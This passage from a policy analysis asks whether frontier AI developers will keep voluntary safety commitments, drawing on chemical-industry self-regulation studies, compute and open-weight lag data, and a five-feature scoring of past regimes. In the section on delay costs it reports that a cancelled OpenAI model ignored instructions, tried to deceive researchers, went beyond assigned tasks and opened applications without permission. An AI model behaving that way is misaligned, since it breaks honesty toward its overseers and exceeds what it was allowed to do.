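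With this adjustment, the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. The reduction was 85.9% for accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes.

The 69% figure is probably too high. It implies that members' plants would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. It is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, partly because there were just 304 accidents in the data. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched each member's plant with non-members' plants that had similar measured characteristics, and found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Matching can't adjust for unmeasured differences, so this estimate may be too low. Even the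 smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, point to costs and benefits to explain why the same companies kept their promise about safety better than their promise about pollution. A company that has fewer accidents faces fewer lawsuits and lower insurance costs, and it can often improve safety just by getting senior managers to pay attention. The programme encouraged this attention by having chief executives sign the yearly reports and answer to one another at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so the company gained little from releasing less.

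Testing a model for faults that would embarrass its developer after release is more like preventing accidents, because the developer benefits directly. Withholding a profitable model is more like paying for pollution control. If the comparison holds, average results from Responsible Care would underestimate compliance with promises to test for such faults and overestimate compliance with promises to withhold profitable models.

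### Third-party certification

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warned against relying on programmes without independent certification, and King and Lenox thought the programme might need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders". The compulsory audits that began in 2005 tested part of that advice.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the final version of the 2013 draft, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It measured how emissions at members' plants changed after certification began, then subtracted the change at non-members' plants over the same years to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new law or a recession. It found no discernible effect of certification on emissions under several sets of assumptions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary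 self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

One likely reason is that auditors certify a company's management system. They check that the company has procedures and can demonstrate progress, but the certificate sets no limit on emissions. By 2005 the law also covered most of the programme's original requirements, which left less for an audit to improve. These studies also estimate only the effect of adding certification, which would be small if the programme had already prevented most of the accidents it could.

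Certification has done better elsewhere. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires companies to pass an independent audit to be certified. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* studied thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than average, and that they improved further after adopting it. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, attracted dirtier companies and only later required an audit, as part of a certification modelled on ISO 14001. The original standard had required the audit from the beginning, which may have kept careless companies from applying.

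The wider evidence on certification is thin. Resources for the Future's *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* found only 37 relevant studies of schemes that certify goods and services as sustainable. Just 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found a benefit.

Anthropic and G42 have promised outside reviews, which would resemble the chemical industry's audits because the reviewer would check whether a company follows a framework that it wrote itself. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that such reviews would change behaviour little unless the framework sets demanding limits.

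### The 33/50 programme

Companies sometimes make promises to a regulator instead of a trade association. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to join its voluntary 33/50 programme and reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The national goals were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies reported their own progress.

Researchers disagree about whether the programme worked. In 1999 Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that it had led to significant reductions. According to Innes and Sam (2008), who also studied the programme, Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears once the analysis allows for time effects, which are changes that reach all companies in a given year, such as cheaper equipment or stricter laws. Emissions were also falling at companies that never joined, so a study that ignores the general trend will overstate the programme's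 effect.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective*, repeated the test on individual plants and again found no benefit. Their title describes a programme with no specific incentive to join, but Innes and Sam found that regulators rewarded participating companies with lighter scrutiny. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft lists Innes and Sam among those who think such programmes work.

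The sceptics explain the 1999 result better, but they have not settled the question. Either way, a regulator that rewards companies for signing up may increase participation more than it reduces pollution.

### Reviews of many schemes

Responsible Care and 33/50 might be unusual, so it helps to look at many programmes together. The widest review is *Using regulation as a last resort* (McCarthy and Morling, 2015), from the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. It scores 161 voluntary schemes in many sectors, just over half of them in the EU, as low, medium or high on up to three measures.

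| Measure | What a low score means | Share of assessed schemes with a low score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target achievement | Members missed most targets, or fewer than half complied | 64% |
| Target ambition | Targets were weak compared with the policy goal | 78% |
| Uptake | Too few companies took part | 57% |

In all, 82% of the schemes scored low on at least one measure. The RSPB calculated each scheme's overall impact by multiplying its scores, counting low as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. A scheme therefore scores zero if hardly any companies join, even if its targets are ambitious and all its members meet them. This rule is harsh, but it suits problems in which one company outside the scheme can undo the work of those inside.

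The RSPB found that 34% of schemes that ran alongside other policies, or under a credible threat of regulation, avoided a low score on every measure assessed, compared with 8% of the rest. The gap supports the idea that companies comply partly to prevent a law, though the second group also includes schemes for which the RSPB had no information about government policy.

The review has clear weaknesses. The RSPB, which campaigns for environmental regulation, set out to question a British policy of regulating only as a last resort. The review could assess fewer than 20% of the schemes on all three measures. It scored schemes from published reports, and for most of them it couldn't tell whether the scheme had caused the recorded changes. Its 64% is therefore a rough estimate of how often schemes miss their targets and doesn't measure their effect.

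Reviews that do look at effects are not much more encouraging. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found in a 2008 meta-analysis that companies in voluntary environmental programmes did not improve more than companies outside them, and that the programmes relying on members to monitor themselves did worse. In *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016), Coglianese and Nash concluded that such programmes generally have small effects, where researchers find any, and that the best ones depend on the threat of regulation and pressure from communities.

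### How far the evidence carries over

Most of these studies are American, concern pollution and use data from the 1990s. The RSPB found that environmental schemes performed significantly better than other schemes, so the record on pollution may overstate how well promises about AI will be kept. Chemical companies also had to publish their releases through the Toxics Release Inventory, which has no equivalent for AI developers. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because outsiders would have nothing to measure.

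The number of companies, by contrast, is a reason to expect better compliance with the AI commitments. Responsible Care had about 130 to 160 members in an industry of well over a thousand companies, while the Seoul commitments have twenty signatories. Olson's reasoning implies that the signatories should free ride less than the chemical companies did, though the evidence that concentration helps is mixed.

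The number of companies also affects which programmes researchers can study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join at the same time, which makes it hard to identify a programme's effect. All American nuclear operators, for example, belong to INPO. Statistical studies therefore tend to cover industries with many companies, where free riding should be worst. Most of the leading American AI developers signed the Seoul commitments on the same day, so a similar study would have very few non-signatories to compare them with.

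## Measurements of the frontier AI industry

Outsiders have fairly good measurements of how few companies lead AI development, how quickly rivals catch up, and how fast the technology changes. They know much less about what safety work costs and what happens to a model before its release, and most of that information comes from the companies themselves.

### Developers, cloud companies and chipmakers

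*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier of AI capabilities. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, also counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. A looser definition includes more companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected international governance to concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

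The best estimates of developers' computing power come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, converts each developer's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The estimates include chips for all uses, from research to serving customers.

| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
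| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

All five signed the Seoul commitments, if SpaceXAI counts as the successor to xAI. Their shares are a rough proxy for m, the market share in the compliance condition. By this measure, the AI industry is much closer to the earlier example's case of four equal companies than to its case of fifty.

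Revenue is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI (2026) put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*). Estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's individual shares are less reliable because they count partners' sales differently. When a partner sells products built on its models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% until 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*).

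OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. A newcomer with enough money could therefore rent a great deal of capacity, though Epoch AI thinks the top developers may use a much larger share within a few years.

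The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an advanced AI chip have between one and three, according to Belfield. The companies that carry out those steps are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a registry of chip transfers.

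Belfield compares the most concentrated steps of one supply chain with every controlled good in the other, which probably exaggerates the difference. Competition in chip design has also grown since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of those it shipped the quarter before. But nobody has built a rival to the most concentrated manufacturing steps, which took decades and trillions of dollars to develop.

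A concentrated chip supply helps a regime that rations chips, such as the one Belfield proposes, in which countries could import advanced chips only if inspectors had certified their AI regulation. It matters less for the Seoul commitments, which don't make anyone's chip supply depend on compliance. Nvidia has signed them, but it promised to assess its own models, not its customers.

### A small field with an insecure lead

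Some legal scholars go further and argue that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. Training a model costs a lot and answering a question costs little, much as a railway is expensive to build and cheap to run. Users also generate data that could improve the model and so attract more users.

Goldstein and Salib reject this for several reasons. They argue that training costs are small relative to the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion, in a year when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Capability also grows slowly with computing power, so a developer willing to accept a slightly weaker model can spend far less. Developers now improve models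 largely by training them in virtual environments that engineers build, which makes users' data less important.

Recent evidence mostly suggests that the frontier AI industry is competitive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model within the past few years. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) for its o3 model and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. In 2017 Google had just invented the design behind today's language models and looked like the obvious future monopolist, but two start-ups then overtook it.

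GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek trained a better model about two years later for just over $5 million, but that number covers only the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs make up a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, so the full cost of catching up is much higher than $5 million. Epoch AI also found that followers spend less partly because they can skip many expensive experiments by learning from the leaders' publications, from rumours and from the output of the leaders' models.

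Goldstein and Salib are writing about prices and antitrust law. They agree that only a handful of companies work at the frontier, but their argument changes what that concentration implies for compliance. Olson's small groups can share the burden of good behaviour partly because each member expects the others to remain. An AI developer belongs to a small group but could fall out of it within months, which makes any promise that slows it down riskier.

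### Safer versions of a dangerous model

In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, creating a compliant substitute for a dangerous model. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic gives up some sales to customers with sensitive uses but keeps nearly all its other sales.

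An earlier model can serve the same purpose. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, after the model failed internal safety tests. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers who wanted the cancelled model could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which had been OpenAI's best model a few weeks earlier.

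Developers have good compliant substitutes for deploying a dangerous model, but much worse ones for developing it. Safeguards on a public version don't stop a thief from copying the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) or stop the model from disobeying its developers inside the company. A developer that stops training can offer only its existing models, which lose value as rivals release better ones.

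### Outside supply, measured in months

The usual measure of outside supply is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

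Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, including an average lag of four months across general abilities in the first part of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for hacking skill. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
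| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skill | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skill | 6–7 months |

The private benchmarks probably measure real ability better, since a developer can train a model towards questions it has seen. The hacking tests are the most relevant to the Seoul commitments, and they also show a longer lag than the general indexes. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from Z.ai, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

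Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. AISI had found a gap of 6–10 months in hacking skill for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's average for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. The release doesn't contradict Amodei's statement, because general benchmarks don't measure dangerous skills.

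Open-weight lag is also an imperfect measure of outside supply, which here counts only companies that did not sign. Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu AI, an original Seoul signatory, and Amazon signed too. In general ability, the outside supplier is Moonshot, which did not sign and is about three months behind. In hacking, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight field in October, so models from non-signatories were at least six or seven months behind then. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make every lag in the table too short.

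The close substitutes are also cheaper. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that a cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

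If one signatory withheld a model, an equivalent that anybody could download might appear within three to ten months, and one from another closed developer sooner. The followers might take a little longer than the table implies, because some of them train on the leaders' output and can't do that with a model nobody outside the company has used.

### The price of a document and the price of delay

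Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety tests or the related legal work, so the cost of compliance can only be roughly bounded. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Epoch AI. If a company of that size employed 200 people at $1 million each to write its framework, test its models and handle the legal work, and also gave 1% of its computing budget to testing, it would spend $600 million a year, or 1.5% of the computing budget. These assumptions are meant to overstate the cost, and a framework alone would cost a tiny fraction of the total. Belfield likewise expected compliance to be a small fraction of development costs, partly because companies assess risks before a large training run anyway.

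Delay is a far greater burden, and Anthropic provides the clearest example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

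Idle chips account for little of that cost. Six weeks of Anthropic's computing would cost about $4.6 billion, but most of the chips stayed in use during the delay. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers, and final training runs took a small share of the research half. If Anthropic's split is similar and a pretraining run takes a tenth of its research computing, the delay freed about $230 million of computing, which the company could use for other work.

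The larger cost is the revenue lost to delay. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year and is growing by 10% a month. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew much faster in the first part of 2026, at about 18% a month. If a six-week delay pushes all the company's growth back by six weeks, its revenue will be about 12% lower than it would have been, or $6 billion a year, for as long as it stays behind. That is ten times the generous estimate for testing. The $6 billion figure is probably near the upper end, because customers go on buying existing models and because growth also depends on how many chips a company can get. But it leaves out customers who switch to a rival and never return.

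Six weeks is also 45% of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the closed models in early December. At the same time, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to alignment and safety work, according to a reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The public gains much less from the delay than the company gives up. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and so did everybody else's work. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown, and that the United States could not slow down for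 that long without an international agreement because its lead over China is much shorter. This is an extreme form of the free-riding problem, since one company bears a cost of perhaps billions of dollars for a benefit that its rivals mostly cancel.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was probably cheaper. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model because it fell short on safety. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the model had ignored instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to work much better without human help. But the name suggests an update to an existing model, which would have cost much less than a new one. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost something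 like a month of sales of a better product.

Its reasons for withholding the model were partly commercial. A model that deceives users and opens applications without permission is a bad product, and customers would have found out. Withholding it was more like Responsible Care's accident prevention than its pollution control. A harder test would be a model that works perfectly but would help somebody build a weapon.

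A delay would also hurt some signatories more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on their models, so a long delay would threaten the whole business. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies with large incomes from other sources, which could absorb a delay more easily. A signatory such as IBM or Samsung, which is not trying to build frontier models, would lose very little.

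### What outsiders can and cannot see

How much an outsider can detect without a developer's help varies widely from one item to the next.

| Item | What an outsider can establish |
| --- | --- |
| Published safety framework | Whether it exists, and what it promises |
| Released model | Much of what it can do, by testing it |
| Large data centre | Where it is and roughly how much power it uses |
| Developer's total computing power | An estimate, sometimes uncertain by a factor of 2.5 |
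| Purpose of a given computation | Almost nothing |
| Model in internal use | Almost nothing |
| Decision to start, delay or stop training | Nothing |
| Security of model weights | Nothing, until a theft becomes public |

Belfield considers it easiest to monitor whether companies have published what they promised. Released models are nearly as easy to check, so AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI can estimate the gaps between their capabilities to within a few months. Data centres are hard to hide because the largest use as much electricity as a city. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that infrared imaging can detect an undeclared data centre by its heat.

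From the outside, however, a data centre looks much the same whatever it is doing. Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training runs from power use. Even total computing power is hard to estimate. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over time. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, a wide range because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses.

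Cloud companies can see far more, because their billing records already show which chips a customer used, for how long and how those chips were connected. Software using such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, their suppliers could report on large training runs. But nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. The suppliers also have mixed incentives, since Google both rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's machines, so it has no independent supplier that could report on it.

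Official figures don't fill the gap. Ansari found that the United States, the EU and Britain all relied on companies' self-reported computing figures and had no independent way to check them.

Internal models are the largest gap in measurements of the industry. A developer can use a new model for months to write code and run experiments before outsiders learn that it exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the main rules that apply to models above a set amount of training computation and found that none imposes a duty based on the computing power used to run a model after training. The EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, but regulators have barely worked out what that means in practice. The Seoul promises cover development as well as deployment, so a company could breach them without selling the model.

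The two decisions to hold back show how little outsiders know about training. The public learned of Anthropic's delay from Amodei's essay of 30 November, and news outlets such as Axios then reported the delay (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation from a newspaper report that OpenAI confirmed. If either company had decided to go ahead, nobody outside would have known there was a decision to make. A tally of publicly known restraint therefore misses cases in which a company considered restraint and rejected it.

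The security of model weights is equally hidden. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection, and in 2024 Belfield wrote that no developer met the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved in the two years since, but outsiders can't confirm it. Anthropic delayed a training run partly for security reasons, which suggests that at least one leading developer was dissatisfied with its own security.

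Amodei has proposed laws that would, among other things, place outside evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That access would be close to what INPO's inspectors have at nuclear plants, but no Seoul signatory is obliged to grant it.

### Faster than its rulebooks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI released three models in September and planned a fourth for October. In 2024 Belfield wrongly expected monitoring to take little work, because each company would train a frontier model only once or twice a year and most of the important advances would come in jumps every one to two years.

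Computing power is growing quickly too. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Newer chips do more with each watt, so its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Researchers at OpenAI are also handing more of their work to AI. The value of their use of coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, has recently doubled about every month.

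Safety frameworks change much more slowly. OpenAI published its first in December 2023 and replaced it sixteen months later, in April 2025. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and completed the first major revision thirteen months later, in October 2024. Google DeepMind revised its framework more quickly, releasing versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025.

At the rate OpenAI was adding computing power in 2024 and 2025, about fourfold a year, its capacity would have grown more than sixfold in the sixteen months between the two versions of its framework. Capability grows much more slowly than computing power, so that figure overstates how outdated the framework became. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones may be a better yardstick. By most general measures, that lag is shorter than every one of those intervals between versions, so abilities that only a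 few closed models had when a company issued its framework were often available in free, downloadable models before the company revised it.

By the formula for stale rules, if a framework lost half its coverage every year, OpenAI's would still have covered about 40% of what it was written for when the company replaced it, and Google DeepMind's about 60–67%. These figures depend entirely on the assumed half-life. A company can also revise its internal tests without rewriting its framework, in which case the published document would make the company look slower to update than it is.

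Fixed legal thresholds for training computation can come to cover too many models while missing some powerful ones. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 operations will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, so a rule meant for a handful of models would cover hundreds. A developer can also get more out of a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. In Ansari's example, a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in one design would need only 10^24 in another that does more computation when it answers, which would put a powerful model below the EU threshold.

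The Seoul commitments avoid this problem because they define the models they cover relative to the most advanced ones, but they can't update the tests and thresholds in each company's framework. Chips that record how much computation they have done would let an inspector check a company's figures. Leading chipmakers would need between eighteen months and four years to develop them, and spreading them widely enough to be useful would take another four years.

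## Which past regimes frontier AI most resembles

The scores below compare frontier AI with the ten earlier industries on each of the five features. No published study scores all five, so these are new judgements based on the case histories, the statistical studies and the AI figures above. Readers who disagree with a score can change it and recalculate the result.

The comparison is used to calculate an implied rate, which is the average compliance rate of past regimes, weighted by how closely each resembles frontier AI. This rate is worth calculating only if forecasts from similar cases tend to be more accurate than other forecasts.

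### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to show that people often know about similar cases but don't use them unless somebody asks. Kahneman was on a team designing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

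Green and Armstrong tested a way of asking experts for analogies. They sent experts short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts predicted what would happen without a set method. Others listed similar past cases, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10 and noted which outcome it implied. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome implied by each of these experts' most similar case as that expert's forecast.

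Experts were right 32% of the time without the method and 46% of the time with it, compared with 28% for random guessing. The method worked better for experts who could think of at least two cases (56%) than for those who could think of only one (38%). In 22 instances, the experts' own predictions contradicted the cases they had listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule applied to the same cases was right 45% of the time. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and in the nurses' dispute the experts without the method did better.

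Business forecasts give similar results. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that private-equity investors did better with a reference class than with a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what is probably the same test. Investors who forecast from the details of their own deal expected a median return of about 50%, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

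Lovallo and colleagues' second test weighted cases by similarity, as the implied rate does. Ordinary filmgoers read brief summaries of 19 new films and judged how similar each was to earlier ones. The forecast for each new film was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by similarity. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013, *Deciding How to Decide*).

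In the conflict study, Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the experts' cases, including weighting them by similarity. Each was right 39–40% of the time, which was worse than relying on the single closest case. Perhaps weighting suits films because revenue can be averaged, whereas a strike has one of a few distinct outcomes. Compliance rates can also be averaged, which favours weighting. But the film study had many people rating similarity, and the scores below come from a single scorer, so the tests include a forecast from the closest regime alone.

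### The scale and the scores

Each feature gets a score from 0 to 4, and higher scores are more favourable to compliance. Compliant substitutes and outside supply have separate scores, and their average counts as one feature.

| Feature | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Producers: companies making up 80% of the activity | 5 or fewer | 6–20 | 21–100 | 101–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
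| Compliant substitute | Ready at the start; keeps nearly all sales | Ready within a few years; keeps nearly all sales | Partial or undeveloped, or loses many sales | Poor; loses most sales | None |
| Outside supply | Almost none | Under a fifth of the market | A fifth to a half | Over half, or an equal product within a year | An equal product at once |
| Cost of compliance | Almost nothing, or a saving | Low, or moderate and partly repaid | Moderate, or high and partly repaid | High | Could cost a company its place in the market |
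| Observability | Outsiders catch nearly every breach | Most breaches | Some, or only one kind | Few | Almost none |
| Pace of technical change | Slow | Fairly slow | Moderate | Fast | New generations arrive before most rules change |

Frontier AI has one profile for promises to publish a framework and assess models, and another for promises to withhold a model or halt its development.

| Regime | Producers | Substitutes (compliant, outside) | Cost | Observability | Pace |
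| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone treaty | 4 | 2.5 (2, 3) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tanker treaty | 1 | 3.5 (4, 3) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chemical weapons treaty | 0 | 4 (4, 4) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Nuclear plant safety | 2 | 4 (4, 4) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Chip-factory gases | 2 | 3 (3, 3) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Car emissions | 3 | 3 (2, 4) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| DNA screening | 2 | 3 (4, 2) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Infant formula | 3 | 2 (2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
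| Online hate speech | 4 | 4 (4, 4) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Responsible Care | 1 | 2 (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **AI: publish and assess** | 4 | 4 (4, 4) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **AI: withhold or halt** | 4 | 1.5 (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DNA screening scores 2 for producers because 23 companies have about 80% of capacity, even though four lead the bulk market. The tanker treaty scores 2 for observability because inspectors could easily see missing equipment but rarely saw illegal discharges. The ozone treaty scores 3 for pace because CFCs themselves barely changed, although the treaty set off rapid work on replacements.

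The AI scores matter most, since they enter every comparison.

| Feature | Publish and assess | Withhold or halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producers | 4: four or five developers lead, and OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI companies | 4: the same companies |
| Compliant substitute | 4: a company can sell the model it has tested | 2: a safeguarded version or an older model can stand in for a release, but little can stand in for a halted training run |
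| Outside supply | 4: a rival that publishes nothing takes no customers from those that do | 1: non-signatories trail by about three months in general ability and six or seven in hacking |
| Cost | 3: probably under 2% of what a leading developer spends on computing | 0: a six-week delay might cost up to 12% of revenue, and a lead lasts only months |
| Observability | 2: anybody can read a framework, but few outsiders see the tests | 0: outsiders can't see a decision to start, delay or stop training |
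| Pace | 0: Anthropic released three versions of its top model between June and November 2026, while developers took 7–16 months to revise a framework | 0: the same |

The score of 4 for producers is the least certain, because nobody has measured the leading companies' share of frontier development. Counting six leading companies instead of five would lower the score to 3.

### Distances, weights and implied rates

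The distance d between two profiles is the average absolute difference between their scores on the five features, and the weight is w = 1 − d/4. Identical profiles have a weight of 1, and profiles that differ by four points on every feature have a weight of 0. For example, profiles of 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 3, 4, 3, 3, 3 differ by 0, 3, 2, 2 and 3 points, a total of 10, so d = 2 and w = 0.5.

The hate speech code and the promises to publish and assess differ by one point on cost and one point on pace, and match on everything else. The total difference is 2, so d = 0.4 and w = 0.9.

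Calculating the implied rate also requires a compliance rate for each regime. Most records give a low and a high figure, and the calculation uses their midpoint. Nuclear safety and Responsible Care have no published rate, so their ranges are guesses from indirect evidence. The low end for chip factories is also a guess.

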